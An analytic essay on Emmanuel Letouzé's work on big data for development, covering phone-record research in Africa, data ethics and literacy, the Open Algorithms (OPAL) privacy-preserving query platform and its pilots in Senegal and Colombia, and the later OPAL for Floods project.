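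Their fear of competing figures is only partly justified, because an outside figure can protect the public when a statistical office has lost its independence. Taylor and Schroeder (2014), in *Is bigger better?*, describe how Argentina's official inflation became suspiciously stable after the government dismissed the statisticians responsible for the consumer price index in 2007. Alberto Cavallo, an Argentine economist at MIT, wrote a program that collected supermarket prices from the web and used them to build his own index, which matched people's experience of prices better than the government's did.

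Letouzé and Jütting see some truth in the view that poor countries should pay for regular censuses and surveys first, but they ask who gets to decide which statistics are "basic". That is a fair question about gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, which they consider a poor guide to welfare. It is a weaker reply for the census, which Letouzé needed to measure the errors in Senegal's phone records.

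### Niger and Norway

Letouzé also doubted that missing data causes poverty. Poor countries tend to have poor statistics, he told Rajpurohit, but that doesn't show which causes which. He asked whether Niger would become Norway if it had Norway's statistical system, and thought Norway could thrive for decades without collecting any data. He called the opposing view "Bismarckian" because it assumes that governments are enlightened and mean well, so that bad outcomes can only come from bad information or a lack of skill. He thought the arrival of so much new data had given officials a perfect excuse for earlier failures.

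He admitted that nobody claims statistics would turn Niger into Norway, and that he was attacking an undertone. The serious case for better statistics is more modest. Letouzé and Jütting themselves reprint a comparison of African economies to an aeroplane with old or broken instruments, whose pilot thinks he is on course but can't be sure. When Ghana updated the way it calculated GDP in 2010, the figure rose by more than 60 per cent, and Nigeria's rose by more than 75 per cent in 2014. Even these numbers are uncertain, as Letouzé put them at 40 and 60 per cent in his own overview three months later.

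Such an error can affect policy, even though nobody became richer that night. Suppose a country owes $40 billion and its government believes GDP is $100 billion. With debt apparently at 40 per cent of GDP, a cautious finance minister may refuse to borrow for new clinics. If GDP is really $160 billion, the debt is only 25 per cent, and the country may have gone without clinics it could afford.

Better data can also help poor people make demands. Taylor and Schroeder cite Morten Jerven, a scholar of African statistics, who argues that being counted can give people access to resources. They also describe how residents of Kibera, Nairobi's largest slum, mapped their neighbourhoods and used the maps to claim public services.

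These examples don't refute Letouzé's main point. A government that doesn't care about Kibera can ignore the map, and Argentina had a working price index until politicians interfered with it. But missing data can do harm even if it isn't the main cause of poverty. His remark about Norway also goes too far if he meant it literally, since a modern state can't collect taxes or pay pensions without records.

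He was more convincing about Niger. He expected a really good statistical system to bring the country big progress, largely because of what it takes to build one. A statistical office needs trained staff, a steady budget and enough independence to publish unwelcome figures. A country that manages all this has improved its government as well as its data. If he is right, a poverty map that foreign researchers make from phone records would give Niger the numbers without most of the benefit.

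### Who decides what counts as harm

Letouzé applied the same political view to the risks of data. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, many people urged phone companies to release their records so researchers could model population movements. He thought they had not explained how this would help, and that the threat to privacy was real.

He and Vinck spoke about such conflicts in January 2015 at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, where Letouzé said of the companies that hold people's records that "it's not their data to start with". They set out their position in Data-Pop Alliance's *“A new and sometimes awkward relationship” on Big Data and Human Rights*. They argued that political participation is the most fundamental human right in a society full of data. By this they meant above all that citizens should be able to help decide what counts as a harm,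 partly through more control over their own data.

The Ivorian phone records he had used in his dissertation show why outsiders may misjudge a harm. Orange had removed customers' identities, but Taylor and Schroeder report that the data still revealed ethnic and geographical patterns in who called whom. The country had recently been through a civil war, and people living there might see that an armed group could use a map of those patterns as a guide. A mathematician in Europe might see the map as a technical achievement.

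Letouzé was not consistent about whether the right to participate or the right to life comes first. In the interview with Rajpurohit, he called the right to life the most fundamental. The two positions are compatible if societies use participation to settle conflicts between other rights, such as life and privacy in an epidemic. But he and Vinck did not explain how millions of phone users could take part in a decision that health officials need within days.

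Later in 2015, in Data-Pop Alliance's *Democratizing Big Data Starts with Dialogue*, he distinguished "thin" data ethics, which consists of precautions such as encryption and obeying existing law, from "thick" data ethics, which adds participation and people's ability to understand what others do with their data. A phone company could meet every thin requirement without asking its customers what they wanted.

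### Companies and foreign researchers

Orange's competition in Côte d'Ivoire involved far less participation than Letouzé had in mind. Taylor and Schroeder found that the national authorities had no part in setting its aims, and that only one of the 250 research teams visited the country. The competition led to 74 papers, but a planned event to discuss the results with people in Côte d'Ivoire had not taken place when Taylor and Schroeder wrote, partly because the organisers feared that the findings would be politically contentious. Orange also had to make its own privacy rules, because Côte d'Ivoire had not signed up to the regional agreement on privacy.

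The winning paper in the development category shows how distance can affect the research itself. It used the phone records to suggest more efficient bus routes for Abidjan, the largest city. But its transport data covered only the formal system, which carries between 10 and 30 per cent of the city's traffic. Small informal operators carry the rest.

Letouzé acknowledged the imbalance and his own place in it. He told Rajpurohit that 15 or 20 people, perhaps only a dozen, were connected to about 80 per cent of the main projects in the field, which he called "quite male-dominated and US-centric". Someone had recently tweeted a photograph of him and three other "pioneers", all middle-aged white men, two American and two French. One of the others was Nicolas de Cordes of Orange, who helped direct the Ivorian competition and attended the Alliance's first informal meeting. The Alliance did include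 critics such as Linnet Taylor, a research affiliate, but its founding institutions were in Massachusetts and London, its office was in New York and its first large grant came from an American foundation.

### Data literacy and regional work

Letouzé's main remedy was data literacy, which he defined in his 2017 slides as "the desire and ability to constructively engage in society through or about data". He told Rajpurohit that data literacy need not turn everyone into a computer scientist, just as teaching people to read did not turn everyone into a novelist. He wanted people to be able to spot a false claim, make better decisions in daily life and hold governments and companies to account. He also warned in the slides that the fight against illiteracy in nineteenth-century Europe went together with more control over citizens. A course that only teaches people to accept official charts could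 have the same effect.

In July 2015 the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, gave $500,000 for a two-year training programme. According to the foundation's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, the money went to the MIT Media Lab and the Alliance for workshops with partners in Colombia, Kenya, Rwanda and Senegal, some of which would prepare local trainers. Letouzé's CV mentions about 30 lectures at three-day courses for officials from more than 20 countries between 2015 and 2019. The training was meant for officials, statisticians, journalists, charity staff and academics. Teaching these groups may be a sensible first step, but it falls far short of the mass movement Letouzé had called for.

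He also planned regional "Data Spaces", where local and foreign partners would do research, teach and hold events in one place. In 2015 he hoped to open the first in Bogotá in 2016 and another in Dakar soon afterwards. Slides from September 2017 add Nairobi and Manila but still present the network as a plan. The work had advanced furthest in Colombia, where the Alliance had a World Bank-funded programme with the national statistical office and agreed in September 2016 to support the government's national Big Data strategy. Such work could give more local people the skills to analyse phone records, but the phone companies still decided who could see the records.

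## The Open Algorithms project and his work today

People trained to analyse phone records still need access to them, and by 2018 Letouzé thought the lack of access was holding back the whole field. He told the science news site SciDev.Net, in *Q&A* (2018), that big data for development was "stuck in a low equilibrium" of pilots and case studies because nobody could use private data at scale. Data-Pop Alliance had run one such pilot, using public Facebook data to follow how people in Botswana talked about public services. When asked, he said that work like this had not had a clear impact on public policy.

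Researchers could get phone records by entering a competition such as Orange's or by negotiating a confidential agreement with a company. Letouzé and Thomas Roca had already argued, in Devex's *Open algorithms*, that the competitions were hard to scale because companies controlled them so tightly. Their alternative was Open Algorithms (OPAL), a project in which approved, published algorithms run on a company's own servers and only aggregate results leave the servers. According to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *OPAL Case Study*, the idea arose in conversations at the partnership's launch in 2015. Data-Pop Alliance, the MIT Media Lab, Imperial College London, Orange and the World Economic Forum founded the project, and Letouzé directed it from 2017 to 2020.

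### How OPAL works

Companies had usually protected their customers by removing names and numbers before releasing records, but this protects people less than it seems to. The Innovator's *A New Take On Privacy By Design* cites research on the phone records of 1.5 million people, in which four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. Someone who knew where a neighbour had been on four occasions could probably find the neighbour's record and read the rest of it. A company can blur the data until this becomes impossible, but the data then lose much of the detail that makes them useful.

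In *OPAL* (2017), de Cordes, de Montjoye and Smoreda explain why the project sent the code to the data instead. They built on SafeAnswers, a system MIT researchers developed in 2014. Each algorithm has to pass three checks before anyone can use it. Other researchers review the published method, technicians certify that the code works and protects privacy, and a local board considers the intended use. The board matters because totals without names can still put a group at risk, as with the ethnic patterns in the Ivorian records.

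The project called this board a CODE, short for Council for the Orientation of Development and Ethics. Slides by OPAL (2018) describe a mostly advisory council of 10 to 12 organisations, each with one unpaid representative, that meets every quarter and also hears complaints. De Cordes and colleagues describe a stronger council that must approve every algorithm before it can run. But the phone company then chooses which approved algorithms to install, so the council cannot make a company allow a use it favours. The company can also refuse access altogether during a conflict or political crisis.

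### One query for population density

Suppose a health planner in Dakar wants to know how many people spend the night in each district during a week in September. The steps in this example follow de Cordes and colleagues' design.

1. A researcher writes and publishes an algorithm. For each customer, it finds the mast the phone used most often at night and notes the district. The algorithm passes the three checks, and the phone company installs it.
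2. The planner logs in, selects this algorithm and enters the week and the districts. She can't ask about a named person or run code of her own.
3. The platform confirms that she has permission, then runs the algorithm on each customer's records separately. Every customer gets a new pseudonym for each run, which makes it harder to link the results of different runs.
4. The platform adds up the individual results. It finds, say, 8,000 customers in one district, 3,000 in another and 4 in a third. A privacy check might hold back the last figure, because a group of four is small enough to identify.
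5. The planner receives a table of totals with a digital signature that proves where it came from. The platform keeps a record of her query. Letouzé told SciDev.Net that a blockchain, a shared log that is hard to alter, would show who had asked what.

The last step matters because totals that look harmless separately can reveal a person when combined. If one query counts 101 customers in a district, and the same query counts 100 when it excludes anyone who visited a certain clinic, then exactly one of those customers visited the clinic. A fixed menu of algorithms makes such combinations harder to construct, and the log lets the company spot a suspicious series of queries afterwards. *OPAL* (Oehmichen, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes several layers of privacy protection for this reason, also using population density as its example.

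OPAL can make phone data safer to use, but not more representative. The planner still has a count of one company's customers. To estimate the whole population from it, she has to correct for sample bias, which in Senegal required a census.

Letouzé was thinking about emergencies as well as planning. He told The Innovator that rescuers often don't know where to go after floods in Dakar or landslides in Colombia, and that distress messages on social media may mislead them, as he had already warned about Haiti. He wanted to know where everyone had been ten minutes before the disaster. That would require same-day records, which the first OPAL platform didn't have.

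### The pilots in Senegal and Colombia

The partnership and a World Bank fund gave OPAL a $250,000 seed grant, and the French development agency (AFD) then put €1.5 million into two pilots. In *Open Algorithms*, Ricard says the team started by asking local organisations what they needed. Health and jobs were among the priorities in Senegal, while Colombians gave more priority to transport and to peace after decades of conflict. People in both countries worried more about weak institutions and privacy rules than about the technology.

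| | Senegal | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| Phone company | Sonatel, part of Orange | Telefónica Colombia |
| Ideas for uses | 46 | 40 |
| Phone records available by the end of 2018 | Two years | Three years |
| Technology by the end of 2018 | Whole system running on real records, still in security tests | Server installed, demonstration version with three algorithms |

The first version in Senegal was much simpler than the design. According to the OPAL slides, testers could only view population density, call volume and migration figures that the team had calculated in advance, not run new queries. The figures came from 2013 records, which were about five years old by then.

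The pilots also produced contracts, local councils, training and approval from the data protection authorities, all of which took time. IPAR, a Senegalese research group, had to negotiate at length with Sonatel before it could start on its plan to map weekly markets. In Colombia, the team had too few staff to keep up the interest its first workshop had created.

Fundación Ideas para la Paz, a Colombian peace organisation, wanted to use the records to estimate displacement, track where small-scale drug dealing moved after a police operation, and find out which prisons housed people running extortion schemes by phone. The last use is close to police work, which makes independent oversight more important. But the foundation also sat on the Colombian council, so it helped oversee a system it planned to use.

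By the end of 2018 the pilots had shown that a phone company, a statistical office and outside researchers could agree on such a system and get it running, but not yet that it improved decisions. The partnership placed OPAL in the second of its three stages, in which partners develop a solution, and left the effect on decisions for a later study.

OPAL's leaders hoped to expand to ten more countries by 2025 and estimated the cost at about €500,000 for each new country or industry, or €5 million for all ten. Jain, one of the platform's developers, lists Colombia and Senegal as the places where it was deployed.

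### Flowminder's version

In early 2020 the founders asked Flowminder, a non-profit that analyses phone data for aid and development, to take over OPAL for phone companies. Flowminder got funding from AFD and the Hewlett Foundation, and chose to run its first project in Haiti with the operator Digicel. Letouzé joined the advisory board and called the transfer "an important milestone in scaling the OPAL concept".

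Flowminder kept the central idea but used its own software, FlowKit, which also runs behind a company's firewall. It planned a national committee in each country and a "freemium" model, with coarse statistics for free and more detailed ones for a fee. The fees were meant to reduce the need for grants, which had paid for the pilots, but a small charity might struggle to afford the most useful figures.

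FlowKit already had users at operators in Haiti, Ghana, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Namibia, and at Mozambique's telecoms regulator. The founders had spent three years getting their own platform into two countries, so handing over to an organisation with existing contracts made sense. Data-Pop Alliance kept teaching the original idea. Its *DPA Presents Hands-On OPAL Workshop at HumMingBird Conference in Turkey* describes a later session where participants queried a mock-up filled with synthetic phone data.

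### Who should hold the data

OPAL leaves the most sensitive records with the companies that collect them. When a SciDev.Net interviewer suggested that private ownership was part of the problem, Letouzé replied that it was "a very good thing". He argued that a company has a strong reason to prevent leaks because its reputation depends on it. A government could give itself a legal right to data on everyone's movements, and he asked the interviewer to imagine Trump, Erdoğan or Putin with that power. The only alternative he could see was to stop collecting the data. He accepted that a society might choose this one day, but it would lose a way to understand epidemics and crime.

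His fear of governments is reasonable, but keeping data on a company's server protects it less than he implied, because a state can order the company to hand over its records. *OPAL's vision to leverage data for societal development* (Pentland and Letouzé, 2017) cites Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency as one source of public concern. The first of those disclosures was a secret court order requiring the phone company Verizon to give the agency its customers' call records. Reputation also protects people less in a country with only two or three operators, because unhappy customers have few alternatives.

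Critics also object that this arrangement entrenches corporate power. If only the company holds the data, it can decide which questions to allow and what to charge for the answers. Orange already sold statistics on people's movements through a service called Flux Vision, and de Cordes and colleagues expected that companies could earn money from OPAL's algorithms too.

Letouzé acknowledged the imbalance of power. He proposed to "incentivise, or force, or goad" companies into letting others query their data, with oversight from a data protection authority, universities and a local board. Separate rules would limit the companies' own use of the data. His proposal would meet much of the objection if the law gave one of those bodies the power to compel access. In the pilots, though, Sonatel and Telefónica took part by agreement, so OPAL still depended on their goodwill.

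Some countries have since tried an option he didn't consider in the interview. According to the World Bank's *From pilots to policy*, The Gambia's statistical office gets access to phone data through the telecoms regulator, the first formal arrangement of its kind in the West African bloc ECOWAS. Under a World Bank model contract, phone companies supply their data to the regulator. This gives a statistical office a steadier supply because it doesn't have to negotiate with each company. But the arrangement also gives a public body the kind of access Letouzé wanted to avoid, so its safety depends on how independent the regulator and the courts are.

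In 2021–22, Letouzé was a member of a European Commission expert group whose report, according to Columbia SIPA, was titled *Empowering society by reusing privately-held data for official statistics*.

### Was access the main obstacle?

Letouzé's 2018 diagnosis implies that public policy would benefit once officials could routinely use private data. Fischer, Cameron and colleagues (2025) examined a broader version of this belief in *Revisiting the assumptions of the data revolution as an accelerator*. They identified the unstated assumptions in *A World That Counts* and compared them with later research. That 2014 report to the UN Secretary-General had presented better data as a way to speed up progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030.

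The supply of data had grown enormously, and much of the new data came from private companies. Fischer and colleagues cite an earlier review that found 100 datasets built from big data, covering 15 of the 17 Sustainable Development Goals. Yet progress towards the goals had largely stalled since 2020. Fischer and colleagues concluded that officials' demand for data and ability to use them had not kept up with the supply, and that statistical systems had not received the extra money they were supposed to get.

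This doesn't cleanly test Letouzé's view, because the pandemic and wars also set back the goals, and a growing supply of data in general doesn't mean that officials can get phone records. The World Bank's account, which followed a March 2026 workshop in Abidjan, supports him on that point. Voice of Nigeria's *ECOWAS, Mauritania Experts Meet on Regional Statistics* (2026) also reported the workshop. The Bank's economists no longer consider phone data experimental in West Africa, and they cite migration statistics from The Gambia and maps of living standards in Côte d'Ivoire. But they still list legal authority and agreements with operators among the main things a country needs to go beyond pilots.

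They add that an agreement will go unused if the statistical office lacks computers and trained staff. Access therefore looks necessary but insufficient. Letouzé partly anticipated this, since OPAL included training and local councils. In his 2015 remarks about Niger and Norway, he blamed politics more than missing data. In a 2018 interview, he attributed the lack of policy impact mainly to the lack of access. The later evidence fits his 2015 view better.

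### Barcelona and Human AI

From February 2021 to May 2023 Letouzé held a Marie Curie fellowship, an EU research grant, at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. He studied how big data and AI could help explain crime and violence in Latin America, the Caribbean and Africa. He had worked on this in Colombia since 2017 through Ciudata Segura, a project with the Inter-American Development Bank. *Overview and Outlook 2020* (Yáñez, Letouzé and colleagues, 2021) lists the project's two questions as why crime concentrates in certain places and why some people turn to it while others don't, neither of which his London model could explain.

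Over the same years he developed an idea he calls "Human AI", meaning AI and data systems designed around human development and democratic control. He introduced it with Pentland in a 2018 paper, *Towards a Human Artificial Intelligence for Human Development*. As Data-Pop Alliance's *Making Measurement Matter* summarises it, AI is both a tool for societies and an analogy for how they could work. Just as a machine-learning system compares its results with a target and adjusts itself, a society could agree on a goal, try a policy, measure the result and adjust the policy.

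Suppose a city wants more children to attend school. It offers free buses in half its districts, publishes attendance figures for every district and extends the scheme if it works. Parents may then object that attendance is a poor goal when the lessons are bad. Letouzé's version lets people revise the goal as well as the policy.

The analogy is weakest on politics. An engineer sets a machine's target, but people disagree about what their society should aim for, and a minister may prefer to hide a failed policy. Letouzé's later work emphasizes culture and participation more. He was lead author of a chapter on "a Human AI culture for development and democracy" in a book from UNESCO and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Columbia SIPA dates his work on it to 2022, while Data-Pop Alliance's publication list gives 2023.

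In *Making Human Measurement Matter for Human Development*, a more recent chapter for the book *Human Development and the Data Revolution*, Letouzé gives data three roles. As a lens, data help people see a problem. As a language, they let people discuss it, provided enough people are data literate. As a lever, they help people change it. In the school example, the attendance figures are the lens, the parents' argument depends on the language, and the decision to extend the buses or improve the lessons is the lever.

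### His present posts and OPAL for floods

Letouzé still directs Data-Pop Alliance. A 2025 profile from Berlin Science Week also lists adjunct teaching posts at Columbia, Sciences Po and ESADE, a business school in Barcelona. His Columbia page announces a course on gender data from autumn 2023 and lists him as both an adjunct associate professor and a visiting professor. He is also an associate scientist at ELLIS Alicante.

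The Alliance has become a medium-sized organisation funded by project grants. Yáñez and colleagues report 28 projects in 23 countries for 2020, with a core team of 27 and about $1 million from 22 donors. That year it began to extend OPAL's ethics councils to its other major projects and set them up in eight countries. Its work in late 2025 included studies of online abuse of women politicians in Brazil and of care services in Nepal and Dhaka, according to Data-Pop Alliance's *Our Latest Quarterly Update (Q4 2025) is Out!*.

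OPAL has changed considerably. Data-Pop Alliance's *OPAL for Public Data and Good* now describes it as a system that helps governments and aid groups make decisions and coordinate their work. The main pilot, OPAL for Floods, is in Senegal. It combines satellite images, other datasets and reports from residents, and uses machine learning to predict where and when a flood may strike and whom it will affect. Officials could then warn residents, move pumps into place or send cash to households before the water arrives.

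The Alliance still promises to send the code to the data, but its description of OPAL no longer centers on phone companies. It also writes that OPAL and its technology "have already proven effective" and cites a project in Morocco that used Google search trends, satellite observation and an online survey through Facebook. These may be good sources, but using them doesn't show that OPAL's original method of querying a company's private records works.

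The World Food Programme's accelerator, which supports new aid projects, chose the humanitarian version as one of four early-stage projects from 379 applications. The team presented it in Dubai in early 2025 (Data-Pop Alliance, *Our Latest Quarterly Update (Q1 2025) is Out!*, 2025). Later that year, OPAL for Floods also won a place in an accelerator run by Mercy Corps Ventures, which backs projects that act before a disaster strikes.

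These awards show that experts thought the plan was promising. Judging whether it works would require counts of the floods it predicted, the floods it missed and its false alarms. The Alliance's project description and 2025 updates give neither these figures for Senegal nor a count of households that received help before a flood. Data-Pop Alliance's *Our Latest Quarterly Update (Q3 2025) is Out!* (2025) reported that the Alliance was still piloting the system in the third quarter of 2025. In the fourth quarter, the Alliance was still developing the early warnings and cash transfers.
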